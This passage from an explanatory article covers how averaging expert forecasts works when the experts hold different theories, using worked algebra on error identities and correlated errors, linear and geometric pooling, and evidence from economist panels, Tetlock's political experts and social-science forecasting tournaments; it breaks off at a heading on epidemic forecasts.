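# Averaging expert forecasts when the experts hold different theories

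## How averaging forecasts works and when differences between forecasters help

Forecast aggregation combines several people's forecasts of one quantity or event into a single forecast. The simplest and most common method is to take the mean or median of the individual forecasts. Governments and scientific bodies use such aggregates for the economy, epidemics, earthquakes and sea-level rise, usually because no single forecaster has a good enough record to be relied on alone.

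Forecasts differ partly by chance and partly because forecasters have seen different data. Forecasters may also use different underlying models, meaning the formal or informal theories that take them from evidence to a forecast. If ten experts with ten different theories estimate the risk of some disaster, how useful is the average of their estimates?

The credibility of a forecast, meaning how far a user can justifiably rely on it, has two parts. The first is expected accuracy, or how close such forecasts come to the outcome on average over many questions. The second is whether the stated uncertainty is correct. Events given a 10% probability should happen about one time in ten (statisticians call this calibration), and 90% ranges should contain the true value nine times in ten. A forecast can do well on one part and badly on the other. A weather service that announces the long-run frequency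 of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. A panel of experts can come close to the truth and still give a range that is much too narrow.

### The error of a mean

Call the true value θ, the forecasts x₁ to xₙ, and their mean m. Each forecaster's error splits into two pieces:

xᵢ − θ = (xᵢ − m) + (m − θ)

Now square both sides and average over the forecasters. The cross term contains the average of xᵢ − m, which is zero, because deviations from a mean cancel out. Rearranging what remains gives

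(m − θ)² = average of (xᵢ − θ)² − average of (xᵢ − m)²

The squared error of the mean equals the average squared error of the forecasters minus their spread, which is the average squared distance of the forecasts from their mean. The economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page call this the Diversity Prediction Theorem. Romaniega (2023) points out in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* that it is Pythagoras's theorem in n dimensions. According to *Generating Accurate and Diverse Members of a Neural-network Ensemble*, Krogh and Vedelsby proved a version in 1995 for neural networks whose forecasts are weighted unequally.

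The spread of the forecasts cannot be negative, so the squared error of their mean never exceeds the average squared error of the individual forecasts. The best individual forecast may still be more accurate than the mean.

If the true value is 10 and three experts forecast 7, 9 and 17, the mean forecast is 11 and its squared error is 1. The individual squared errors are 9, 1 and 49, which average 19.67. The spread, which is the average squared distance of the forecasts from their mean, is 18.67. The squared error of the mean always equals the average individual squared error minus the spread, here 19.67 − 18.67 = 1. The forecast of 17 was the least accurate of the three, but including it improved the mean. Without it, the mean would have been 8 and the squared error 4.

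If a forecaster whose model does not suit the question gives 29 in place of the 17, the spread rises more than fivefold, to 98.67. The average squared error rises even more, to 123.67, so the squared error of the mean goes from 1 to 25. The panel would have done much better with only the other two members.

A larger spread therefore does not by itself make the average forecast more accurate. The identity subtracts the spread from the average error, but both terms depend on the same forecasts, so moving a forecast to widen the spread generally changes the average error too. Romaniega gives an example with two forecasters in which the spread rises from 0.04 to 0.14 and the squared error of the mean becomes more than forty times larger. A large collective error can occur with a large spread, as it does for the forecasts 7, 9 and 29. Romaniega quotes a lecture in which Page suggests otherwise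 by attributing the madness of crowds to like-minded people who are all wrong. Page is more careful in his book *The Diversity Bonus*, where he warns that choosing the most diverse group makes even less sense than choosing the most accurate individuals.

Before the outcome is known, a user of the panel can compute the spread of the forecasts but not their average error. If the outcome is 15, the mean of the forecasts 7, 9 and 29 is exactly right, but the user can't tell from the forecasts alone whether the mean is right or far off. The user needs some other reason to think that the third forecaster has an appropriate model, one that represents the processes that decide the outcome, within the range of conditions where it holds.

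### Correlated errors

The identity concerns one question with one outcome. For expected accuracy over many questions, what matters is how the forecasters' errors move together. Suppose that n forecasters are unbiased, so that their errors average out to zero in the long run, and that each has the same error variance σ², which is then the expected squared error of any one of them alone. Suppose also that every pair has the same error correlation ρ, the degree to which the two miss in the same direction at the same time. The squared error of their mean contains n terms of expected size σ² and n(n − 1) cross terms of expected size ρσ², all divided by n². That comes to

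σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Only the second term shrinks as the panel grows. With ρ = 0.8, the expected squared error is 0.82σ² for ten forecasters, less than a fifth below that of a single forecaster, and still 0.80σ² for a thousand. With ρ = 0.2, ten forecasters reduce it to 0.28σ². A result of Clemen and Winkler's on correlated experts prompted the paper *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991). Under the formula here, n forecasters are equivalent to n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent ones, so ten are equivalent to about 1.2 at ρ = 0.8 and about 3.6 at ρ = 0.2.

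Perrone and Cooper (1992), in *When Networks Disagree*, ran into this limit with neural networks. They proved that averaging N estimates with independent errors and zero bias divides the squared error by N, so in principle enough estimates can give any desired accuracy. They then trained networks to recognise printed characters, starting each from different random settings. Averaging two networks gave a striking improvement, but the gains had levelled off after six or eight because the networks made too many of the same mistakes for their errors to be independent.

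Experts who share a theory are in a similar position. Suppose, for illustration, that two experts' errors correlate at 0.8 if they share a theory and at 0.2 if they don't, and that all the experts are unbiased and equally accurate. The average forecast of ten experts then performs as follows.

| Ten experts divided equally among | Expected squared error of the mean | Expected spread |
|---|---|---|
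| one theory | 0.82σ² | 0.18σ² |
| two theories | 0.52σ² | 0.48σ² |
| five theories | 0.34σ² | 0.66σ² |
| ten theories | 0.28σ² | 0.72σ² |

The average of two experts' forecasts, one from each of two theories, has an expected squared error of 0.60σ², which is lower than the error from averaging ten experts who share a theory. This is the best case for theoretical diversity, meaning differences that come from the forecasters' underlying models and not from chance or different data.

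The last column matters for reporting uncertainty accurately. The two columns add up to σ² in every row (the error identity again, now in expectation), so the panel with the closest agreement has the largest error. Someone who treated that panel's ten forecasts as independent would divide their sample variance by ten and estimate a squared error of 0.02σ² for the mean. The true figure is 41 times as large, so the error bars would be too narrow by a factor of more than six. For ten theories, the same mistake makes them too narrow by a factor of less than two. Climate scientists have argued at length about what agreement between models is evidence of.

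Real theories are seldom equally accurate or free of bias. If every theory on the panel omits the same process and therefore errs by an amount b in the same direction, this adds b² to the squared error of the mean, however many experts there are. Differences in accuracy also complicate the choice of panel. In *Optimal Forecasting Groups*, Lamberson and Page (2012) sort forecasters into types. Members of a type are equally accurate, and their errors correlate more with one another's than with those of other types. They find that the most accurate type should be in the majority in a small group, whereas the type whose members correlate least among themselves should dominate a large one. The formula above makes this plausible. Suppose one type has an error variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6, and the other has a variance of 1.5 and a correlation of 0.2. A single forecaster or a pair should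 come from the first type, but a panel of three or more does better if drawn entirely from the second than entirely from the first. With ten forecasters, the error variance of the mean is 0.42 for the second type and 0.64 for the first.

### When one more forecaster helps

Under equal weighting, which gives every forecaster the same influence, admitting a tenth expert means giving that expert a tenth of the say. (Performance weighting, in which influence follows measured success on questions with known answers, is the main alternative.) Let e be the error of the existing mean of n forecasters and s the newcomer's error. The new mean has the error (ne + s)/(n + 1). Write M for the average of e² over many questions, S for the average of s², and C for the average of the product es. The expected squared error of the new mean is then

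(n²M + 2nC + S)/(n + 1)²

and this is smaller than M exactly when

S + 2nC < (2n + 1)M

Perrone and Cooper derived the same condition for deciding whether to add a network.

With nine forecasters and M = 1, the condition becomes S + 18C < 19. If the newcomer's errors are unrelated to the panel's (C = 0), the newcomer improves the mean with any S below 19, so even an expert whose squared error is eighteen times the panel's helps a little. If C = 0.9, the limit drops to 2.8. At that limit, the correlation between the newcomer's error and the panel's is only about 0.54, so even a moderate correlation can rule out most of the squared error that would be acceptable at C = 0. Once C reaches M, no newcomer can help under equal weighting, because S can never be smaller than C²/M.

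A negative C raises the limit but does not remove it. The forecast of 29 erred in the opposite direction from the mean of 7 and 9, which gives C = −38 on that one question. Its squared error of 361 was still far too large, because the left side of the condition comes to 209 and the right side to 20. Davis-Stober, Budescu and Broomell (2015), in *The Composition of Optimally Wise Crowds*, prove that in large groups diversity trades off against accuracy at a constant rate, a result that allows for biased members.

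Applying the rule requires M, S and C, which come from a record of forecasts and outcomes. Perrone and Cooper had such a record in the data they held back from training, and weather and epidemic forecasters can build one over time. A panel estimating the risk of an event that has never happened has no such record, so whoever invites the tenth expert has to guess S and C.

### Whether different theories make different mistakes

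The argument so far has assumed that experts with different theories make less correlated errors. Hong and Page (2009), in *Interpreted and generated signals*, give a reason to expect this. They distinguish generated signals, which are the truth plus noise, like an instrument reading, from interpreted signals, which are predictions from a model that considers some attributes of the situation and ignores the rest. Generated signals can have independent errors. But Hong and Page prove that independent interpreted signals are negatively correlated in their correctness, so when one model fails, the other is more likely than usual to succeed.

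For example, suppose that three attributes, each independently favourable or unfavourable with equal chance, decide an outcome, which is good when at least two of them are favourable. Three forecasters each look at a different attribute and predict a good outcome if it is favourable and a bad one if it is not. Each is right 75% of the time. No two are ever wrong together, because two attributes that agree decide the outcome. If their errors were independent, any two would be wrong together one time in sixteen. The correlation between any two forecasters' successes is −1/3, and a majority vote of the three is always right. If all three looked at the same attribute, a majority vote would be right 75% of the time, the same as each forecaster alone.

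Hong, Page and Riolo (2012), in *Incentives, Information, and Emergent Collective Accuracy*, simulated larger crowds of this kind and let the members revise their models. Collective accuracy fell when members could copy more successful neighbours. It became highest when members worked alone and were rewarded more for being right when others were wrong, although these crowds contained the least accurate individuals.

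The attributes in these models fully determine the outcome, and every forecaster has had long feedback from which to learn the best use of the attributes considered. The argument depends on both conditions, and rival experts may not meet them. If five attributes decide the outcome and all three forecasters ignore the same two, their majority is right only 81% of the time, and adding forecasters who look at the same three attributes would not change that. Experts on rare disasters have had little feedback of any kind. Rival theorists also often look at the same facts but disagree about what those facts cause, and the argument does not cover this kind of difference. It therefore gives a fair reason to expect lower error correlation only where each theory captures part of the real process and forecasters have learned from experience how to use it.

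A related and much more famous theorem, published by Hong and Page in 2004, makes a stronger claim but supports less. They summed it up as "diversity trumps ability". It concerns problem solving, not averaging forecasts. Algorithms search for the highest value of a function, each taking over where the previous one got stuck, and under certain conditions a randomly chosen group outperforms a group of the best individual searchers. The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized the theorem in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). It is false as stated because it lacks a necessary assumption, and it is close to trivial once she adds that assumption. The premises guarantee that every searcher alone sometimes fails, that all of them together never fail, and that many copies of one searcher do no better than a single copy. For a pool of six searchers, the theorem amounts to comparing fifty random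 draws, which almost certainly include all six, with fifty copies of the best one.

Thompson also criticized the computer experiment that accompanied Hong and Page's theorem, in which ten random algorithms from a pool of 6,840 beat the ten best. She reproduced this result, then assembled groups that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure. Each of these groups did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She concluded that the experiment shows the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists had long known, rather than the benefits of diversity.

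Kuehn, in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017), called Thompson's mathematical objections incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, but granted that her point about randomization was valuable. Singer, in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019), defended diversity as the explanation and argued that the dispute shows the need for a clearer measure of diversity. Grim, Singer and colleagues, in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), found that the result was sensitive to how random the problem was, and they advised against reading such models too broadly. Romaniega sides with Thompson and adds a theorem in the same style, with somewhat different assumptions, in which ability trumps diversity.

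That last exercise is perhaps the most informative, since it shows how much the conclusion depends on the assumptions chosen. None of this affects the error identity, which is plain algebra, or the argument about interpreted signals. But the 2004 theorem is about something else, so it doesn't prove that a panel with more theories will forecast better.

### Averaging probabilities

Many risk estimates are probabilities of a single event, and why they differ affects how one should combine them. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, 2018) begins with three forecasts of rain in Tel Aviv on the same Friday, of 60%, 77% and 90%. The mean is about 76%, but whether that is a sensible summary depends on how the forecasters arrived at their numbers.

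Forecasters who accept the same theory may hold different evidence. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, illustrate this with a basket that contains a fair coin and a two-headed one. Someone draws a coin at random, tosses it and gets heads. An observer who sees the toss should give a probability of 2/3 that the coin is the two-headed one. If two observers both say 2/3 after watching the same toss, the right combined answer is 2/3, which is also the mean of their forecasts. If they watched different tosses of the same coin, it has landed heads twice and the right answer is 4/5, but the mean is still 2/3.

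When forecasters hold separate evidence, their average is too close to 50%. Ranjan and Gneiting proved in 2010 that averaging calibrated forecasts produces this underconfidence. The common remedy is extremizing, or moving the average toward the nearer of 0% and 100%. For years forecasters chose the size of the move by trial and error. In the partial information model, Satopää and colleagues derive it from the overlap in what the forecasters know. They represent all the evidence about an event as a line of unit length, with small positive and negative contributions along it. The event happens if the total is positive, and each forecaster sees the sum over some part of the line. If two forecasters both say 70%, the combined answer is 70% when they have seen the same quarter of the line and 90% when they have seen different quarters.

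A later paper, *Partial Information Framework* (Satopää, Jensen and colleagues, 2015), extends the approach from probabilities to quantities and tests it on two sets of real forecasts. One came from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers to forecast political events, and the other from 416 students who guessed the weights of 20 people from photographs. In both, the paper's method of combining forecasts outperformed the standard averages. This is good evidence that forecasts often differ because people draw on different information, not merely because of noise.

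However, the model requires that all forecasters be calibrated and start from a common prior, the probability they would give before seeing any particular evidence. The prior matters a great deal for rare events. Suppose two experts start from 1%, see independent pieces of evidence, and both arrive at 5%. Each piece has multiplied the odds by about 5.2, so the two together give about 22%. The usual method of extremizing would instead have pushed the average of 5% down toward zero.

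No way of combining forecasts is safe without some knowledge of how the experts' evidence is related. Arieli and colleagues describe two experts who each see one of two signals, where the event occurs exactly when the signals differ. Each expert can only forecast 50%, and nobody could recover the answer from those two forecasts, even though the two signals together determine it.

Suppose instead that the experts' theories exclude each other, and that one implies a 1% chance of a disaster and the other 50%. If both experts have already seen the same evidence, they have no separate evidence to combine, so extremizing has no justification. Under the rules of probability, a user who cannot decide between the theories should multiply each forecast by the probability that its theory is right, and add the results. This is a linear pool, the weighted arithmetic mean of several probabilities or probability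 distributions. Equal weights give 25.5%, which reflects the user's doubt about which expert to believe and is not a number either expert believes. It depends on the assumption that the two theories are equally likely to be right and that no third one is.

When experts forecast a quantity, a linear pool shows the doubt about which theory is right if the user looks at the whole distribution. Suppose one theory predicts 7 and the other 29, each with a standard deviation of 1. The pool has a mean of 18 and a standard deviation of about 11, with two separate humps and almost no probability near 18. A user who reports only the mean gives a value that is almost impossible under both theories.

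Geometric pooling is the main alternative to linear pooling. For a single event, it takes the geometric mean of the odds, where the odds are the probability divided by one minus the probability. Forecasts of 1% and 50% have odds of 1/99 and 1, whose geometric mean is about 0.10, which corresponds to a probability of about 9%. The results of the two methods differ by a larger factor as the probabilities get smaller. If nine experts say one in ten thousand and the tenth says 50%, the linear pool gives 5% and the geometric pool gives about 0.025%, which is 200 times smaller.

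The linear pool suits cases where one model is right and each model's weight is the probability that it is the right one. A theory that forecasts a high risk and has a tenth of the weight then adds a tenth of its forecast probability to the aggregate, however low the other forecasts are. The geometric pool treats the experts as comparable judges whose errors multiply the odds up or down and should cancel out on that scale. It also gives an aggregate of zero if any single forecast is exactly zero.

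Hill (2026) notes in *Confidence, aggregation and decision* that the usual defence of geometric pooling is that it fits with the updating of beliefs. Suppose that a warning sign appears, of a kind that precedes 80% of such disasters and occurs 20% of the time otherwise. The two experts move from 1% and 50% to about 4% and 80%. The geometric pool of the new figures is 29%, the same as updating the old pool of 9%. The equally weighted linear pool of the new figures is 42%, whereas updating the old pool of 25.5% gives 58%. The linear results differ because the weights were kept fixed. The warning sign was more likely under the second theory (50% against about 21%), so that theory's weight should rise to about 0.71, and with the revised weights the linear pool is also 58%. Someone who uses a linear pool to express doubt between theories therefore has to update the weights on the theories as well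 as the experts' forecasts.

Linear and geometric pooling can both go wrong when experts agree on the answer for opposite reasons. Hill imagines two members of a central bank committee who must judge whether a rise in interest rates would leave both the labour market and the property market largely unharmed. Laura, the labour specialist, gives 90% for the labour market and 10% for property. Ray, the property specialist, gives the reverse. Each arrives at 9% for both together, so a linear pool also gives 9%, whatever the weights. But if each is right about their own field and the two markets are independent, the answer is 81%. Geometric pooling also gives 9% when applied to that single question. Applied to the four possible combinations of outcomes, and rescaled to add up to one, it gives 25%, so its answer depends on how the question is divided up. The remedy is to ask the experts for the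 parts of their reasoning as well as the final number, and to judge whose model is appropriate for each part.

The same inquiry can help separate differences in evidence from differences in theory, which a list of ten probabilities does not distinguish. If the experts share their evidence and answer again, the differences that came from evidence should shrink, while most of those that came from theory should remain. If two experts still say 1% and 50% after this exchange, the user has to judge the theories themselves, and weighting the experts equally is one way to do so.

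## Economists and political experts who hold rival theories

Economic forecasters publish numbers regularly, and official statistics soon show how far off they were. Many forecasters belong to recognisable schools of thought. A Keynesian expects changes in total spending to drive the economy over the next year or two, a monetarist looks first to the supply of money, and a supply-side economist looks first to taxes and other incentives to produce. Researchers can therefore use their forecasts to test directly whether averaging cancels more error when forecasters hold different theories than when they share one.

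### Combining forecasts across schools

Batchelor and Dua (1995), in *Forecaster Diversity and the Benefits of Combining Forecasts*, ran this test on economists from the Blue Chip panel. A monthly newsletter prints the panel's forecasts by name, along with their average. Armstrong (2001) gives the details in *Combining Forecasts*. Twenty-two economists forecast real gross national product, inflation, corporate profits and unemployment 6, 12 and 18 months ahead. They had also reported their theoretical assumptions, which were 43% Keynesian, 20% monetarist and 12% supply-side, and their techniques, which were 48% judgement, 28% econometric models (systems of equations fitted to past data) and 24% time-series analysis (extrapolating patterns in the past values of a series). None of the theory percentages gives a whole number of people out of 22, so they are presumably average weights. If so,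 the study compared economists who leaned towards different theories, few of whom relied on only one.

Averaging the forecasts of two economists reduced the mean squared error by 9.2% on average, and averaging ten reduced it by 16.4%. Including the remaining twelve reduced it only slightly more. The reduction was larger when the economists made different theoretical assumptions than when they made similar ones. Using different techniques also made the reduction larger, but by less, perhaps because many of the economists used more than one technique.

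These gains are averages, and someone who already follows a good forecaster may still do worse after adding a poor one. Batchelor and Dua therefore proposed a second measure of the benefit, the probability that combining reduces the error variance. The earlier condition for adding a forecaster shows why theory should affect this probability. If a user's present forecaster has an error variance of 1 and a second forecaster's errors correlate with the first's at 0.8, averaging the two helps only if the second's error variance is below about 1.23. At a correlation of 0.2, the limit is about 2.38. A forecaster from a rival school can therefore be much less accurate than one from the same school and still be worth including, if the rival's errors are in fact less correlated with those of the present forecaster.

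There would be less reason to average across schools of economists if one school reliably forecast better than the others. Batchelor and Dua (1990) examined this question in *Forecaster ideology, forecasting technique, and the accuracy of economic forecasts*, and Armstrong credits them with the conclusion that "all forecasters are equal". Batchelor (1990), in *All Forecasters Are Equal*, reexamined track records that an earlier author had taken as proof of unequal skill and found an error in the test. With the right statistic, the rankings looked much like what luck would produce among equally accurate forecasters. Armstrong also cites a comparison of twelve American econometric services in which those that ranked high in 1971 tended to rank low in 1972. Zarnowitz, in *Has Macro-Forecasting Failed?*, adds that monetarist models did not produce dependable forecasts either.

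Finding no differences among a few dozen forecasters is weak evidence that none exist. But a user who can't tell which school is better has no basis for weighting them unequally, and if the schools are about equally accurate, including a rival school does little harm. Both points favour a mixed panel with equal weights, which Armstrong also recommends unless there is strong evidence for other weights.

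### How soon the gain runs out

In *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, reissued in March 2026, Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) used a much longer record to measure the effect of panel size. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters has run every quarter since 1968 and has had about 40 participants in recent decades. For each quarter up to mid-2023, they drew a random group of forecasters and averaged its members' errors, then computed the mean squared error over all quarters. They repeated this 30,000 times for every group size from one to twenty, separately for economic growth and inflation at one to four quarters ahead.

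Averaging five forecasts of next-quarter growth reduces the mean squared error to 84% of a single forecaster's, and averaging fifteen reduces it to about 81%. For inflation, the figures are 66% and 61%. With five forecasts, the typical error falls from about 4.3 percentage points to 4.0 for growth and from 1.9 to 1.6 for inflation (both are annualised quarterly rates). Diebold and colleagues conclude that five to ten representative forecasters capture most of the gain.

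They also prove that the previous section's correlation formula holds exactly for any panel if one averages over all possible groups of a given size, even though real panels don't meet its assumptions of equal accuracy and equal correlations. In this case, σ² is the average error variance, and ρ is the average covariance between forecasters divided by that variance. For next-quarter forecasts, ρ is 0.80 for growth and 0.58 for inflation.

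Batchelor and Dua's results fit the same curve. An average correlation of about 0.82 implies a reduction of 9% for two forecasters and 16% for ten, close to what they found, and no more than 18% for a panel of any size. The panel included economists from several schools, so a large share of the pairs must have combined different theories. With so high an average, the errors of economists from rival schools can't have had a correlation anywhere near the 0.2 that the previous section used for illustration, so theory made a difference only within a narrow range.

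One reason is that some events are unforeseeable. An oil embargo or a pandemic adds the same error to every forecast, whatever the theory behind it, and this raises the measured correlation between forecasters' errors. Averaging then looks less useful than it is, because no forecaster could have avoided that shared error. Suppose that 70% of each forecaster's squared error comes from unforeseeable events and that the correlation is 0.8. Averaging a large panel removes only 20% of the total squared error, but that is two-thirds of the 30% that better forecasting could have removed.

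Averaging helps more with inflation than with growth, and the range of models economists use may explain why. Diebold and colleagues point out that very simple equations, which predict growth from its own recent past, are hard to beat over short periods. Inflation behaves in more complicated ways, so economists have reason to try a wider range of models, and their forecasts differ more. This would be an example of theoretical diversity improving the average forecast, but the explanation is partly conjecture because the test groups were drawn at random rather than selected by theory.

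Formal models make the sources of disagreement visible. *The Diversity of Forecasts from Macroeconomic Models of the U.S. Economy* compares forecasts from six models with professional forecasts around five American recessions. Each model used only a few data series, but their mean forecast was nearly as accurate as the professionals' mean. The models' forecasts varied about as much as the professionals' did. These differences came from the models' information and estimated parameters as well as their assumptions, so only some of the disagreement was theoretical.

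### When a panel loses its diversity

The Blue Chip newsletter's founder recruited panelists from different sectors of the economy to get different predictions. In *Has herding undermined the collective wisdom embodied in the Blue Chip consensus?*, Ferderer and Freedman (2016) argue that much of this diversity later disappeared, even though the panel stayed at about 50 forecasters. They use "herding" to mean that forecasters copy one another's numbers or adopt one another's models.

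A narrower spread of forecasts is not enough to establish herding, because forecasters also agree more when the economy becomes steadier and easier to predict, as the American economy did from the mid-1980s. A steadier economy should also reduce the error of the average, whereas if forecasters are copying one another, that error should stay the same or grow. Ferderer and Freedman compared the two halves of the period from 1977 to 2011. The forecasts of annual growth made 18 months before the end of the target year changed as follows.

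| | 1977–1993 | 1994–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the individual forecasts | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Average absolute error of the panel's mean (percentage points) | 1.13 | 1.27 |
| Average absolute error of a naive forecast that repeats the previous year's growth (percentage points) | 2.08 | 1.51 |
| Squared error of the mean as a share of the average individual squared error | 46% | 71% |
| Years in which growth fell outside the panel's entire range | 2 of 17 | 9 of 18 |

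The naive forecast improved by 27%, which shows that growth had become easier to predict. The panel's mean nevertheless got slightly worse, and its advantage over the naive forecast shrank from 46% to 16%. In every year from 1997 to 2000, even the most optimistic member forecast too little growth. In 2008 the whole panel forecast too much, although the gap between its highest and lowest forecasts was the smallest in the record, at 1.3 percentage points. The panel's close agreement that year was therefore a poor guide to how certain the outcome was.

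Ferderer and Freedman suggest several causes. Cheap computers let forecasters share models, which are much easier to share than judgement. One firm, Laurence H. Meyer & Associates, gave its clients a PC version of its model and encouraged them to start from the firm's own forecast or the Blue Chip average. The firm won the panel's accuracy prize in 1993 and 1995, which gave others another reason to follow it. Its model was Keynesian and focused on demand, so it was poorly suited to the late 1990s, when productivity grew unexpectedly fast. Academic economists had also come to agree more on theory, and the accuracy prize, which rewarded forecasters who stood out from the crowd, had lost much of its value and publicity.

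The timing of the errors partly supports this account. At horizons of 15 months or more, the mean forecast tended to have larger errors in years when the spread was narrower. This relationship was strongest at 23 months, when panelists can first see one another's forecasts for the year in question. At shorter horizons, a narrower spread mostly went with smaller errors, as one would expect if changes in uncertainty were the main cause.

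The evidence that the loss of diversity has made the mean forecast less accurate is still thin. The rise in the mean's absolute error is not statistically significant, and most of the bad years come from the productivity boom and the financial crisis, which independent forecasters might also have missed. The loss of diversity itself is better established. Variance fell substantially at every horizon, and the mean's advantage over its own members fell in all 22 comparisons, 17 of them significant at the 10% level. A panel of 50 firms may contain only a handful of models, and counting names or institutions would not reveal this.

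### Hedgehogs and foxes

Political experts are often more attached to their theories than economic forecasters are, and they get less feedback. The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed a group of them for almost twenty years and published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, report that the study covered 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends, and that they had made 82,361 forecasts by 2003. Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, put the number at about 28,000. The larger figure probably counts each probability separately, since a typical question had three possible outcomes and the experts gave a probability for each.

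An expert might be asked, for example, whether a government would lose strength, keep its position or gain strength at the next election. Tetlock scored the answers for calibration and for discrimination, which means giving high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't. The average expert did only slightly better than someone who gives each outcome the same probability, and slightly worse than a rule that projects recent trends. Formal statistical models did much better than any group of people.

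Education, experience and political leaning made little difference to accuracy, but style of thinking mattered. Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who know one big thing, and foxes, who know many. Hedgehogs apply a single theory across many subjects and often call events certain or impossible. Foxes use ideas from several sources and express more doubt. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, reproduces the scores on a scale where higher is better and the average expert is at zero. Foxes scored 0.015 and hedgehogs −0.025, worse than random guessing at −0.01. The best statistical models scored 0.07. Hedgehogs did worse in their own fields than outside them, so knowing more about a subject seems mainly to have made them more confident in applying their theory.

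On this evidence, a single hedgehog would be a poor choice of adviser, but averaging the forecasts of a group of hedgehogs improves their accuracy. Collins reports in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that the average of the foxes' forecasts was more accurate than about 70% of individual foxes, while the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs. The two averages were about equally accurate. Tschoegl and Armstrong likewise report that the mean hedgehog forecast differed little from the mean fox forecast.

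The error identity shows how this can happen. Suppose that two hedgehogs with opposed theories give an event probabilities of 90% and 10%, that two foxes give it 55% and 45%, and that the event occurs. The hedgehogs' squared errors are 0.01 and 0.81, which average 0.41, and their spread is 0.16. The foxes' squared errors average about 0.25, with almost no spread. Both groups have a mean forecast of 50%, which has a squared error of 0.25. The hedgehogs' larger spread exactly offsets their larger average error.

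The 95% figure is less impressive than it sounds because it partly reflects how inaccurate individual hedgehogs were. Averaging the hedgehogs' forecasts made them as accurate as the foxes' average, but individual foxes in the study still did worse than simple extrapolation. The example also shows that extreme opinions can cancel out and leave a forecast of 50%, which gives no information about whether the event will happen.

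The result also depends on who the hedgehogs were. Collins notes that they were ideologically diverse, and that no more than a few of them could be right about long-term trends. If a second hedgehog with the same theory joined the one who gave 10% in the example and gave the same forecast, the mean would fall from 50% to about 37%, although the group would have no new information. Tschoegl, who spent six years in Tokyo forecasting the Japanese economy for a bank's clients, says fund managers behaved roughly as if they consulted four foxes, one optimistic hedgehog and one pessimistic hedgehog, and averaged the six forecasts. This balances the extremes, but someone has to decide which positions count as extreme and that the two deserve equal weight.

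Foxes combine ideas in their own heads, so a user who can consult only one person is usually better off asking a fox. But Tetlock ran an exercise that exposed a weakness in foxes' judgment. He asked experts about the break-up of Canada, first as a simple question and then with the future divided into many detailed scenarios. The probabilities for the detailed scenarios should have added up to one, but they averaged 1.58 across all the experts and 2.09 among foxes, who found too many of the stories plausible. When the foxes adjusted their numbers to add up to one, their accuracy fell to the level of the hedgehogs. Averaging separately collected forecasts avoids this mistake because a vivid story gets no extra weight in the calculation.

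### Social scientists and simple statistics

Tetlock's experts answered many questions quickly and probably did not build a model for each. Researchers had better conditions in two later tournaments, which Igor Grossmann and his colleagues ran and reported as the Forecasting Collaborative (2023) in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*. The tournaments covered subjects that social scientists commonly study: political polarization, ideological leanings, life satisfaction, the mood of social media posts, and biases about race and about gender and careers. Teams received historical data on each subject before forecasting, and six months later they could revise their forecasts using new data. In this second round, 120 teams submitted 546 forecasts.

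The organisers compared the teams with three simple statistical methods. One predicted the historical mean, another (a random walk) predicted that the latest value would continue, and the third extended a straight line through past data. The organisers also collected forecasts from 802 members of the public. On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than the simple methods or the public's combined forecast.

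The more accurate teams tended to have expertise in the subject, come from several disciplines, use simpler models and base their predictions on past data. The last two associations are evidence against relying on theory alone. A theory can explain why polarization rises without indicating how far it will move in the next few months, and over such short periods the latest value is often a very good guess. The greater accuracy of interdisciplinary teams is more encouraging for theoretical diversity, but the teams formed themselves, and the interdisciplinary ones may have differed in other ways.

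Expertise in the subject was associated with better forecasts here, whereas Tetlock found almost no benefit from it. The difference might be due to the questions or to the historical data that every team received. An expert who starts from a trend and adjusts it is less likely to be misled by a favourite theory than one who starts from the theory.

### Averaging experts who each hold one theory

*Pooling of Forecasts* (Hendry and Clements, 2002) provides a model of a panel whose members are each committed to a different partial theory. In the model, two forecasters each use one half of the variables that matter and ignore the other half. In the simplest version the two halves are unrelated, so each forecaster's error consists of unpredictable noise plus a part that comes from the ignored variables. The average of the two forecasts contains half of each omission. If the omissions add 1 and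 0.5 to the two forecasters' expected squared errors, they add only 0.375 to that of the average, which is therefore more accurate than either forecast. If they add 1 and 0.2, they add 0.3 to that of the average, which is then more accurate than the worse forecast but less accurate than the better one. In this version, the average is always more accurate than the worse forecast, and it is more accurate than both when the smaller omission adds more than a third as much squared error as the larger.

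This supports averaging the forecasts of rival theories when each theory captures something real and the user doesn't know which is better. But averaging can't eliminate omission error, while a single model with both sets of variables would. In a stable world, combining the theories' information is therefore better than combining their forecasts, and averaging is a substitute when nobody knows how to build the joint model.

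Hendry and Clements point out, however, that when an economy undergoes an unexpected break, most forecasts miss in the same direction, so averaging them offers little improvement over the best one. Such breaks are often what users most want to know about. Ferderer and Freedman cite a count of 62 national recessions in 2008 and 2009. The average of professional forecasts had predicted none of them by the end of the preceding year, even though forecasters in dozens of countries had used many different models.

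A panel of committed theorists also lacks a plain extrapolation, which outperformed many of the experts in Tetlock's study. Adding one is easy, and Armstrong's review suggests that it would help more than adding another expert. In a study of quarterly earnings forecasts for 96 firms, combining two sets of analysts' judgements reduced the average percentage error by 0.6% and combining two extrapolations reduced it by 2.1%, but combining a judgement with an extrapolation reduced it by 5.2%. Experts can improve the combined forecast even when they are less accurate than the model. In another study, of attendance at 15 performing-arts events, a statistical model was off by 31.2% on average and the events' managers by 34.8%, but the simple average of the two was off by 28.9%.

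## Epidemic forecasts from different kinds of model

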